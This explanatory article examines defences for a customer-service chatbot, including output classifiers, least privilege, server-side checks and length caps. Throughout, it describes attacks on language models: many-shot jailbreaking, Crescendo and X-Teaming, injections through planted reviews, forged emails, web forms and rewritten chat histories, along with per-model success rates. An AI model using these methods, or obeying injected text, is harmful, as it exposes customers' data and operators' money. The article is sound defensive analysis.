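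The training set for the first version of the classifier had 478,532 replies, of which 144,721 were harmful. Only 2.2% of the harmful replies had any safe text before the harmful part began, because models that give harmful answers tend to do so from the start. The classifier could therefore get good results in training by guessing from the question whether the reply would be harmful.

Researchers built 332 pairs of replies to test whether the classifier could tell harmful replies from safe ones. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of the classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, flagging the harmful reply but not the safe one. It flagged both replies in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply.

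The last result is the most informative because it suggests the classifier was mainly judging the prompt, which both replies in a pair shared. If it had read the replies but often misjudged them, it would sometimes have got a pair the wrong way round. Instead, it almost always treated the two replies alike. When it flagged a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began. Such a classifier effectively checks the input. It would block the reply to the parent who asked about burns because of the question, which is the mistake that checking the reply should avoid.

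### The correction, and what it achieved

Lenin and colleagues built a second set of 106,043 replies to correct the first version's mistakes. Every safe reply in it is paired with a harmful one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length. About half of the harmful replies begin with safe text. Because the prompt alone no longer shows whether a reply is harmful, the classifier has to use the text of the reply.

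Two failed attempts show why the pairs had to match so closely. In one, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding harmful twins. This halved the false-positive rate, but the share of harmful replies the classifier caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, different models wrote the safe and harmful twins. The score on the matched pairs rose to 88%, but results on public tests hardly changed. Lenin and colleagues think the classifier had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

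They then trained a copy of the first version on the new replies and averaged the weights of the two models. The company released the averaged model, and the table compares it with the first version on six public English tests. *F1* combines the share of flagged replies that are harmful with the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100.

| | First version | Released version |
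|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Harmful replies missed | 30.2% | 19.5% |

This is a clear improvement, but the released version still wrongly flagged one harmless reply in seven. Many of the test replies are about weapons, drugs and similar subjects, so the rate would probably be much lower for replies to ordinary questions about lamps.

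These are also a company's results for its own product. The team chose the two stopping limits using the same six tests. This made little difference to the score, since the average F1 was 83.3 when they chose the limits on half of each test and scored the classifier on the other half. However, they also used mistakes on these tests to decide what the second set of replies should contain. They kept the test replies out of the training data, but they still trained the classifier on the kinds of question it had got wrong. An independent test on new material could easily give a lower score.

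Averaging the two models also reduced the share of onsets detected. In an earlier round of the work, the model trained on the matched replies detected 72.6% of onsets, while the averaged model detected 47.6%. The averaged model had the higher F1, at 81.0 compared with 76.3. An operator who streams replies might reasonably prefer the model that detects harm partway through, despite its lower F1. Lenin and colleagues don't give a matched-pair result for the released version, so it isn't clear how much that version still relies on the prompt.

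### Waiting for several harmful tokens

Li and colleagues use a simpler stopping rule, which they call *delay-k*. Their classifier marks each token as harmful or harmless, and the reply stops when the number of harmful tokens reaches k, which the operator chooses. The main difference from HaloGuard's rule is that the harmful tokens don't have to be next to each other.

Suppose a score of 0.70 marks a token as harmful. If k is 2, both invented replies above would stop at the fourth token, including Reply A, which HaloGuard would let finish. If k is 3, Reply A would finish and Reply B would stop at its fifth token.

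Raising k makes the check more lenient. As Li and colleagues raised it towards 10, the share of flagged replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to about 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to about 91%. They suggest a small k for filtering children's content, where missing harm is the greater worry. For online customer service, they suggest accepting that some harmful replies will be missed, because frequent false alarms would make the service worse to use.

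This advice is sensible for a shop that mainly worries about an occasional rude phrase, but less so for one that worries about dangerous answers, because those can be very short. With k set to 5, the classifier could not stop any one-word answer, and the "Yes" about cleaning products would reach the customer.

Counting also makes long harmless replies more likely to be wrongly flagged than short ones. If the classifier wrongly marked 1% of harmless tokens, a harmless 300-token reply would contain three false marks on average, while a 30-token reply would usually contain none. An operator who uses delay-k should therefore consider the length of its replies when choosing k.

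Li and colleagues trained their classifier on unfinished replies. The largest version wrongly flagged only about 2% of harmless replies, compared with 37% for a classifier of the same size trained on finished ones. It needed only the first 18% of a reply on average. But only 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies in their data came from harmless prompts. Most of the lamp shop's customers ask harmless questions, so these results provide little evidence of how well the classifier would catch the assistant's own mistakes.

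### Checks for problems other than harm

A harm classifier checks only for what its policy defines as harmful, which may not match what the operator fears. HaloGuard's policy treats a rude reply as safe if it doesn't help anyone do harm, and Lenin and colleagues include insults, slurs and attacks on someone's identity in this category. A reply that insulted a customer's religion would probably pass, so the shop would also need a classifier for abusive language.

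The other failures on the lamp shop's list need different checks, because each involves comparing the reply with something different:

| Failure | Possible check on the reply | What the operator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Harm or abuse classifier | A policy that says what is unacceptable |
| Disclosure of internal information | Search for confidential text | The prices and documents to protect |
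| False or costly promise | Factual-support check or promise check | The returns policy and the customer's order |
| Unrelated use | Topic classifier | A list of permitted subjects |
| Unsafe links or markup | Ordinary code | The shop's own web addresses |

A *topic check* can cover the reply as well as the customer's message. NVIDIA offers separate models for topic and harmful content, and one of its examples checks the topic of the incoming message but not of the reply. Checking only the message would stop a plain request for an essay. But if the student asks for a lamp description and then for "a longer version, with more about the French Revolution", the assistant may gradually drift off the subject. A check on the reply can detect that the text is no longer about lamps.

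A *factual-support check* compares the reply with the documents the server retrieved and flags claims that the documents don't support. NVIDIA includes a separate check for *hallucinations*, statements that a model has made up, alongside its checks for safety and personal data. A factual-support check depends on the documents being correct. If the shop has changed its returns period from 60 days to 30 but forgotten to update the policy, the check will approve a reply that wrongly says 60 days.

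A *personal-data check* can find email addresses and phone numbers by their format, but it needs access to the order record to identify whose they are. The assistant may need to repeat a customer's own address to confirm a delivery, but disclosing another customer's address would be a serious breach of privacy.

Promises are the hardest to define. "We will refund you in full" is polite, on topic and free of personal data. A factual-support check might catch it if the returns policy is in the context and the classifier detects that the lamp is two years old. A search for the word "refund" would always catch it, but would also block "We can't refund lamps after 30 days", which is the answer the owner wants.

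A better option may be a classifier that applies a policy written by the operator. Lenin and colleagues mention several recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The lamp shop could forbid replies from offering a refund, discount or delivery date unless the returns policy or order record allows it, and give the classifier both documents to check them against. These classifiers check only finished replies, which is a drawback in a streaming chat but not on WhatsApp.

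## The case for restricting what the assistant can do

Even a classifier that compares each reply with the lamp shop's returns policy will sometimes approve a false promise. If the assistant can only write, the owner then has to deal with a disappointed customer, but if it can also issue refunds, the money may be gone before anyone notices.

Any check on language can fail, so people who favour restricting the assistant advise operators to assume that the model will one day do what an attacker wants, and to limit the damage this can cause.

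### The NCSC's argument

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, made this case in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one databases have for SQL injection. He thinks labels and training don't solve the problem because the model still only predicts the next token.

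David C suggests thinking of the model as a *confused deputy*, an established term for a program with special powers that can be led to use them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so operators can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful.

He advises operators to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to all the assistant's tools, because a successful injection could do the same. They should then constrain those tools with *deterministic* safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules without using a language model. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

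David C says other defences can also help. Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, and logging failed tool requests can reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. But he warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

A deterministic safeguard also has an easier check to make. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* recommends checking whether a proposed action is permitted, whatever led the assistant to propose it. The lamp shop can tell whether a customer bought the lamp, whether the purchase was within the last 30 days and whether the shop has already refunded it, but it can't reliably tell whether the customer is trying to trick the assistant.

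OWASP takes a similar position. It uses the term *excessive agency* for assistants that have more tools, access or independence than they need. This risk rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends enforceable controls on what AI systems can access and do, assuming they will sometimes fail or be fooled (OWASP, 2026).

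Recorded incidents support the concern about excessive agency better than the concern about prompt injection. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security testing, reports that OWASP compared its community vote with 6,639 classified incidents. The vote and the incident data agreed most clearly on the rise of excessive agency. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the figures could also mean that practitioners overrate the threat. The case for restriction holds either way, because a model with too much power can do damage through its own mistakes.

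### Rules in the prompt and rules in the server

An operator might try to restrict the assistant by writing the rules into the system prompt. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a ticket shop to test this. Its assistant answered questions about concerts using one tool, which could fetch any web address. The server also had an admin section with user records and commands to delete them. Outsiders couldn't reach this section directly, but the assistant could, because it ran on the same server.

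The researchers assumed an attacker who could only chat with the assistant and post text about a concert. Four direct attacks tried to use the chat to find out which internal services were running, read user records, delete data, and make a change that produced no visible result. An indirect attack used a planted review, which the assistant would read when an honest customer asked about the concert. In April 2026 the researchers tried each attack ten times on each of seven models.

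They then hardened the prompt by listing the permitted addresses and telling the model to refuse all others. This blocked all four direct attacks on every model. The table totals the results of the four direct attacks under the original prompt and shows the results of the indirect attack under both prompts.

| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded, original prompt | Indirect, original prompt | Indirect, hardened prompt |
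|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the hardened prompt made the indirect attack more successful on Llama. This is doubtful because they also changed the planted review for that test, adding a false claim that the list of permitted addresses now included the administrative section. The new review may have caused the increase. The ten attempts also took place in a single conversation, so earlier attempts could have influenced later ones.

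The clean result against direct attacks also calls for some caution, because the researchers didn't refine their attacks to overcome each model's resistance, as a determined attacker would.

Still, a list of permitted addresses failed all ten times on one model, because the model itself had to apply the list and a review could affect whether it did. Choosing a more resistant model clearly helps, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise against treating any prompt as the main security boundary.

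They recommend enforcing the rule in the server instead. The model would supply only an event number, and the server would check it and build the address. The operator could also block the tool from reaching internal addresses, and require a login for the administrative section. Any of these would have kept the user records safe even when Llama followed the planted instruction.

### Fewer tools and less data

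*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an assistant that summarises someone's emails. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the ready-made tool its developer chose can also send them, so a malicious email could make the assistant forward private information to an attacker. A read-only tool would prevent this.

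The lamp shop could similarly let its assistant read the product catalogue but not change it. OWASP recommends setting this limit in the database, through the permissions of the account that the assistant's tool uses. The database would then reject any request to change a price, whatever caused the model to make it.

According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 guide tells developers to assume that people can discover anything in the hidden context, so the owner should also take the wholesale prices out of the system prompt.

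Researchers at Zenity, a security company, showed how much an assistant can disclose when it has broad access. They built a replica of a customer-service agent and connected it to a test account at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. The agent disclosed complete records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. *Pwn the Enterprise*, an account from the researchers' side, adds that the injection they used no longer works. To limit what the next injection could reach, however, the operator has to reduce the agent's access, because blocking one injection leaves that access unchanged.

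Least privilege is a strong defence against disclosure. It also limits the damage from a false promise, since an assistant without a refund tool can't issue the refund it promises. It doesn't stop the assistant from producing insults or off-topic text such as history essays.

### Checking who is asking

Some information must be kept from one customer but not from another. The assistant needs to tell customers where their own orders are, so the shop can't simply block its access to order records.

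Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public report of a chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor gave it. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the server never checked whether the visitor owned the order. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and delivery details.

Telling the model to discuss only the customer's own orders wouldn't solve this, because the model cannot independently verify who is typing. The server should identify the customer through a login and search only that customer's orders. If the model then requests someone else's order, the search returns nothing.

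OWASP's general rule is that an assistant should act with the permissions of the person it is serving. Companies don't always follow this rule, even for their own staff. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month-long test of two workplace assistants that acted through accounts with more permissions than the people making the requests had.

Identity checks protect each customer's data from other customers, but not the wholesale prices, which no customer should see. They also help limit use of the assistant for unrelated tasks, because they let the business set a quota for each customer.

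### Emails to strangers from the company's address

Many support bots can email a customer a transcript of the chat. In *Hacking AI customer service agents*, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) explain how an attacker could use this feature to send fraudulent emails to strangers. De Ceukelaire had earlier presented the findings at the DEF CON security conference.

In the case the researchers describe, the bot could also continue a conversation by email. It identified the customer by the sender's address, which an attacker can forge. By forging another person's address, the researchers got the bot to send that person a phishing email. The email came from the company's real support address, so the recipient had good reason to trust it.

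Intigriti's write-up doesn't name any companies or count the affected bots. It describes one bot that sent such an email, but reports that most of the transcript services the researchers looked at accepted some form of forged sender. De Ceukelaire's wider project earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends.

A length cap wouldn't have helped, because the instruction was simple. An output classifier might have caught the email, but a polite request to confirm an account can look much like genuine customer service.

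Ordinary access control would have prevented it. The server should require the customer to log in, and send the transcript only to the address on that customer's account. It should treat the sender of an incoming email as a stranger until they have proved who they are. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) also advises businesses not to accept a "from" address as proof of identity, and to list every action their chatbot can perform so that they can check each one.

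The operator has to build these controls correctly. Standard email authentication would stop simple forgeries, but Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe systems that verified one address on an email and then opened the account belonging to another. On another system, they got extra guesses at a security code because the limit treated different spellings of the same address as different people. Fixed rules can contain mistakes too, but a programmer who finds one can usually correct it permanently.

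### Letting the server set prices and refunds

The lamp shop can let the model choose an action without letting it decide the terms. The division of work might look like this:

| Action | What the model supplies | What the server decides |
|---|---|---|
| Quote a price | A product code | The price, from the catalogue |
| Look up an order | An order number | Whether the order belongs to this customer |
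| Replace a damaged item | An order number and an item | Whether the item qualifies and where to send it |
| Refund an item | An order number and an item | Whether the policy allows it and how much to pay |
| Email a transcript | Nothing | The address, from the customer's account |

If a refund qualifies, the server pays it and inserts a sentence that the owner wrote in advance, such as "We have refunded $40 for your lamp." The model writes neither the sentence nor the amount.

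This stops the assistant from paying a refund that the policy forbids, but the model could still promise one by writing "You'll get your money back" in another part of the reply. Fixed templates make such promises easier to police. If all legitimate statements about refunds come from templates, the server can block the word "refund" everywhere else without losing honest explanations of the returns policy. A paraphrase could still get through, so the owner might want a classifier as well.

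### Asking a person to approve

OWASP recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences. The lamp shop could pay refunds of up to $50 automatically and ask the owner about larger ones. It could also limit the number of automatic refunds each day. OWASP points out that such a limit doesn't prevent bad actions but gives people more time to notice them.

Requiring approval for actions such as payments limits the harm from costly promises that depend on those actions. A person who read every reply before the customer saw it could catch any of the five failures, but the assistant would then save the shop little.

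People can also approve the wrong thing. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an email containing a made-up earlier exchange in which support staff agreed to a $4,200 refund. The support system displayed the exchange as genuine, and the assistant took it as approval. They also describe emails that show a person one text and give the assistant another, so the person sees nothing suspicious.

The lamp shop should therefore record approvals somewhere customers can't write to. Before approving a payment, the owner should see the amount, the order and the recipient, taken from the shop's own records, not the assistant's summary. The approval should cover only that payment.

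### Markup and links

*Markup* is the code in a web page that tells a browser to display a link, load an image or run a program. If the lamp shop's page inserts a reply exactly as the model wrote it, the browser will act on any markup in it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user, which means not trusting the text it writes.

The page should *escape* the reply by converting the characters that begin markup into a form the browser displays as ordinary text. Emails and database commands have their own special characters, so the server needs to escape text differently for each destination. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, a setting that limits where a page may load material from. If the shop wants bold text or links in its chat, the page can add back a few kinds of markup.

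Escaping deals with unsafe markup but not with plain web addresses, so the server still has to remove any that aren't on the shop's list of permitted links. This can matter even if the customer never taps the link. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list covers apps that automatically load addresses in a reply, because a request to an attacker's address can carry private information.

Allowing every page on the shop's website may be too broad if customers can post there. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire posted a forum comment about a promotional code that didn't exist, and a support assistant could then cite the comment as though it were company information. The lamp shop should list the pages that its staff control and let the assistant retrieve policies only from those. The second rule would also prevent some false promises.

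### Harm without any tools

The most serious objection to relying on restrictions is that an assistant with no tools or confidential data can still do harm through what it says. It can insult a customer's religion, or tell someone that a 100-watt bulb is safe in a lamp made for 40 watts. Restricting its tools also won't stop the student from having it write his essays.

OWASP's incident data gives this objection some support. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top by recorded incidents, which Invicti describes as the widest gap between the two rankings. In some of those incidents, false information may have led a system to take a harmful action, which restrictions could contain. But if a customer acts on dangerous advice, the shop's server has no action to block.

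The operator could go further and limit the assistant to replies that staff have written in advance, with the model choosing the closest match. This would prevent invented insults and essays, but the model could still choose the wrong reply, and none of the replies might fit a customer's unusual problem.

### What restrictions take away

The other main objection is that restrictions can make the assistant less useful. Businesses adopted language models partly to escape the limits of older chatbots. According to CX Today, those chatbots followed rigid decision trees and failed whenever a customer departed from the script. If the lamp shop restricts its assistant too much, the customer with the cracked shade may get an apology and an email address instead of a replacement.

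Some restrictions take very little away from customers. A customer who can see her own orders on the shop's website loses nothing if the assistant can see only those orders. If the server blocks refunds outside the policy, she can still get any refund the owner meant to offer.

The trade-off is harder when the assistant reads text written by other people. David C endorses a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Anyone can write a product review, so under this rule an assistant that has read one should lose access to the customer's order. Yet a customer might reasonably ask, "Do other people find this lamp fragile, and can I return mine?", which requires both the reviews and the order.

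The shop could divide the work between two models. One would read the reviews and choose "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the server would pass only that choice to the model that handles orders. A planted review might still produce the wrong answer about the lamp, but its text would never reach the model with access to the customer's order.

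## What a short message can still do

A length cap prevents manipulation only if manipulative messages tend to be longer than honest ones, but limits on what an assistant can do work the same way regardless of an attack's length.

### An attack that needs a long message

The best evidence for caps comes from *many-shot jailbreaking*, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues described in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges, called *shots*, in which an assistant complies with forbidden requests, then adds the real request at the end.

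Many-shot jailbreaking exploits *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the context without further training. This is normally useful. For example, a model that reads a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word. In the attack, the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, which can lead the model to comply too.

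The attack never worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five examples, but it worked consistently with 256. In a test using yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behaviour. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Newer models have replaced all five, but how success grew with length still matters when choosing a cap.

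Anil and colleagues found that it followed a *power law*:

average of −log P = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, and n is the number of examples. A lower value on the left means the harmful reply is more likely. C reflects how strongly the model resists at first, α reflects how quickly its resistance falls as the attacker adds examples, and K reflects how much resistance remains however many examples there are.

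Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. These numbers are invented, but they show the shape of the curve:

| Examples (n) | −log P | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the middle figure. The attack's probability of success rises gradually with length, so a cap lowers it but doesn't reduce it to zero. In this case, a cap with room for only four examples would keep the probability below 2%.

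Anil and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness with further safety training, which raised C but hardly changed α. In the example, doubling C to 16 would force the attacker to use four times as many examples for the same chance of success. This only delays an attacker who can keep adding text, but it may be enough if the operator limits the length. Anil and colleagues accept that it might be enough for models with a limited context, but they also warn that an attacker can combine this method with other jailbreaks and so need fewer examples.

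According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but the company wanted users to keep the benefits of longer inputs. That is a good reason for a company whose users want to discuss whole books, though it matters much less for a lamp shop's chat channel.

### When the examples are harmless

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that screening prompts for harmful examples could replace a length cap. The researchers tested publicly downloadable models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

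First they separated the length of the prompt from the number of examples by filling the same space with 128 long examples, 512 shorter ones or 2,048 very short ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the length of the prompt. Then they replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers. The attack worked about as well, and on the Llama models it often worked better. Meaningless placeholder text and a single example repeated hundreds of times also worked.

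A filter that searches for harmful examples would find none in a prompt padded with placeholder text. A length cap would block the longest of these prompts whatever they contained. This is probably the strongest argument for using caps to defend against manipulation.

However, when the prompt began with an instruction meant to undermine the model's safety training, the success rate first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the maximum length. At four characters per token, that first peak is at roughly 2,000 to 4,100 characters. Drupal's default cap of 5,000 characters would let a prompt of that length through, while the lamp shop's cap of 250 tokens would block it. When the padding was ordinary prose, the first peak usually came later, at 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, which is too long for either cap.

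These results are hard to reconcile with the smooth curve that Anil and colleagues found. The two teams used different models and measures. Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks, whereas Anil and colleagues' power law describes the probability of particular replies. Anil and colleagues also found that examples on varied topics worked better than examples on one topic, but Kim and colleagues found little difference. They suggest this is because they took their examples from public collections, while the earlier team generated new ones with a model that was not trained to refuse.

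Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models because their built-in safety filters would have interfered with the tests. A shop that rents a model with such filters may be better protected than these results suggest.

### Later defences, and how long the attacks are

Training may achieve more than Anil and colleagues found. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained a small Llama model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. The original model was highly vulnerable to attacks with 48 examples, but these almost never worked on the retrained one. After training, adding more examples to an attack also helped the attacker much less. But the model could read only 8,192 tokens, so the researchers couldn't test it against attacks with hundreds of examples.

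Attacks with four examples were generally ineffective even before the training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that 256 examples would take about 32,000 tokens, or 125 tokens each. At that rate, a 5,000-character message has room for about ten examples.

Most operators can't retrain a model they rent, but they can change its input. Anil and colleagues added warnings before and after a prompt with 205 examples, which cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt cut it only to 54%.

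Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested a simpler addition. The server adds one exchange, a harmful request and a refusal, after the customer's message. On a small Llama model, this reduced the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Placing the exchange earlier in the prompt was much less effective. The attack still succeeded 58.0% of the time with the exchange at the start and 42.5% with it in the middle.

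To explain this, Chen and colleagues measured the model's internal state. As the number of harmful examples rose from one to 16, the model's representation of the same harmful request moved step by step away from the region associated with refusal. They argue that the examples act like a brief round of harmful training, and that a refusal at the end has the opposite effect. Their mathematics relies on an approximation that doesn't capture every detail of how a model works.

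They also report the average length of the prompts they used with eight models. The third column converts tokens to characters, at four characters per token.

| Model | Average prompt, in tokens | Approximate characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, extra safety training | 1,647 | 6,600 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,987 | 7,900 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,070 | 8,300 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,364 | 9,500 |
| GPT-4o | 2,649 | 10,600 |
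| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,052 | 12,200 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4,357 | 17,400 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5,330 | 21,300 |

The totals include the added refusal exchange, but that is only about 100 characters. If an attacker sent the rest as one message, a 5,000-character cap would block a prompt of average length for any of the eight models, though some individual prompts may be short enough to pass. The margin is thin for the shortest average, 1,647 tokens, which would fit under the cap at 4,941 characters if the text had three characters per token instead of four. The lamp shop's 250-token limit leaves a much wider margin.

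### Attacks shorter than a complaint

In September 2022, Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, had a Twitter bot that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon found that they could take control of the bot and make it repeat embarrassing and ridiculous phrases, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022).

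Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, quotes a post of about 160 characters that led the bot to threaten to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. The post gave a plain instruction that conflicted with the operator's, without any elaborate set-up. Twitter limited ordinary posts to 280 characters, a much tighter cap than most businesses would choose.

Models have improved since then. Two of the recent models that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested resisted all 40 direct attacks, so a crude instruction like this would probably fail on them. That improvement came from the models themselves, and a length cap would have contributed nothing to it.

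A more recent case involved Lena, Lenovo's customer-service assistant. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found that they could use it to steal session cookies, the data that keeps someone logged in to a website. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious*, they needed one 400-character prompt, which began with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications. The rest of the prompt caused the assistant to reply with code that a browser could then run.

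Lenovo confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed the problem without putting customers at risk, according to the copy of Cybernews's report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

A 5,000-character cap allows a message more than 12 times as long as that prompt. The lamp shop's cap of 250 tokens, or about 1,000 characters, would probably have let it through too. A cap below 400 characters would have blocked it, but would also have blocked a customer who took five or six sentences to describe a damaged delivery. Escaping the reply would have been a better defence, because it works for prompts of any length.

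Two incidents can't show what share of attacks are short. Researchers and pranksters may also prefer brief prompts because short ones make better demonstrations. Still, a low cap doesn't make an assistant safe from manipulation.

Even against attacks that need a lot of text or a costly reply, a cap on each message leaves four gaps.

### Short requests with long answers

A request for a 2,000-word essay on the French Revolution takes about 15 tokens. The essay takes about 2,700, at a common estimate of three-quarters of a word per token. AI companies also usually charge more for an output token than for an input token. A cap on the length of the customer's message therefore doesn't limit the reply, which is the more expensive part of the exchange.

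The lamp shop's limit of 300 tokens per reply would make the student collect his essay in nine parts. If he used 15 tokens to ask for each part, he would send 135 tokens. Because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, it would process up to 20,475 input tokens and generate 2,700. His nine requests would fit within a ten-turn limit, and no reasonable cap on the length of his messages would stop him.

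The same is true of harmful content, since a dangerous question can be as short as the one about mixing two cleaning products.

### Harm built up over many turns

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages, each within the cap. Chen and colleagues compared many-shot jailbreaking with two methods that do this. *Crescendo* moves the conversation gradually towards forbidden content. *X-Teaming* uses AI agents to adapt each message to the model's previous replies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without any added defence. AdvBench, like HarmBench, is a standard set of harmful requests.

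| Model and test | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HarmBench | 10.2 | 46.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 10.1 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HarmBench | 10.5 | 57.0 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AdvBench | 10.2 | 88.9 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 63.5 | 77.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 74.8 | 86.2 | 88.0 |

On the two commercial models, the attack that a length cap works best against succeeded only about one time in ten, while the conversational attacks usually succeeded far more often. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact rates may no longer hold. But the comparison suggests that a cap on each message protects least against the attacks that succeeded most often.

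The figures may contain errors, because an automated classifier decided which attacks had succeeded, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes. It is also uncertain how many examples the many-shot prompts in this comparison had. Chen and colleagues say 32, but elsewhere they give different results for 32 examples on one of the models, Qwen 2.5.

Adding the refusal exchange reduced every Crescendo and X-Teaming result to 0.0%. Reductions this complete are unusual, and Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive attackers. An attacker who knew about the added exchange might find a way around it.

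A cap on each message doesn't fully prevent even many-shot jailbreaking, because an attacker can split the prompt across messages. A lamp shop customer can send 2,500 tokens in ten turns, more than the average prompt length for four of the eight models above. Splitting an attack isn't equivalent to sending it whole, since the assistant would reply after each message and its refusals might disrupt the pattern. The risk is still a reason, besides cost, to limit the length of the whole conversation.

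### A history that the customer can rewrite

A limit on the whole conversation works only if the server has an accurate record of it. Some website chats store the conversation in the customer's browser, which sends all of it back to the server with each new message. Before that happens, anyone with some technical knowledge can alter their own earlier messages or add replies that the assistant never gave.

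The British security company Pen Test Partners described a flaw in the assistant on Eurostar's website in *Eurostar AI vulnerability* (2025). The browser sent the conversation history with each request, but the server's safety check covered only the latest message. The testers could therefore send a harmless latest message and alter an earlier one, which the model still read.

A length cap that measures only the latest message fails in the same way. The customer could type "Thanks" and put 100,000 characters into an earlier turn. Invented replies would also make many-shot jailbreaking easier. Anil and colleagues note that the basic form of the attack needs direct access to the model, because consumer services such as ChatGPT don't let users insert an invented dialogue history. A shop that trusts the history in the browser does let its customers insert one.

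The server can fix this by keeping its own copy of the conversation and ignoring any other. This is easier on WhatsApp, where each message reaches the server separately and the customer's phone doesn't supply the history.

An attacker can also write an invented conversation inside a single message, using the markers that tell the model who is speaking. Ackerman and Panickssery tested a defence that removes the genuine markers from the customer's text, so the attacker has to make up substitutes. This alone prevented the attack from succeeding on three of their four sets of test questions. The defence takes very little to implement, and an operator that runs its own model should use it whatever length cap it chooses.

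### Text that arrives by another route

The fourth gap is text that the customer never types into the chat. In 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI assistants. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected organisations that also used Web-to-Lead, which lets the public submit their details through a form on a company's website.

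An attacker could put instructions in the form, and Salesforce would store them with the other details. Later, when an employee asked the assistant about that person, the assistant would read the stored instructions and follow them. The employee's question could be short and innocent, so a length cap on the chat would have had no effect.

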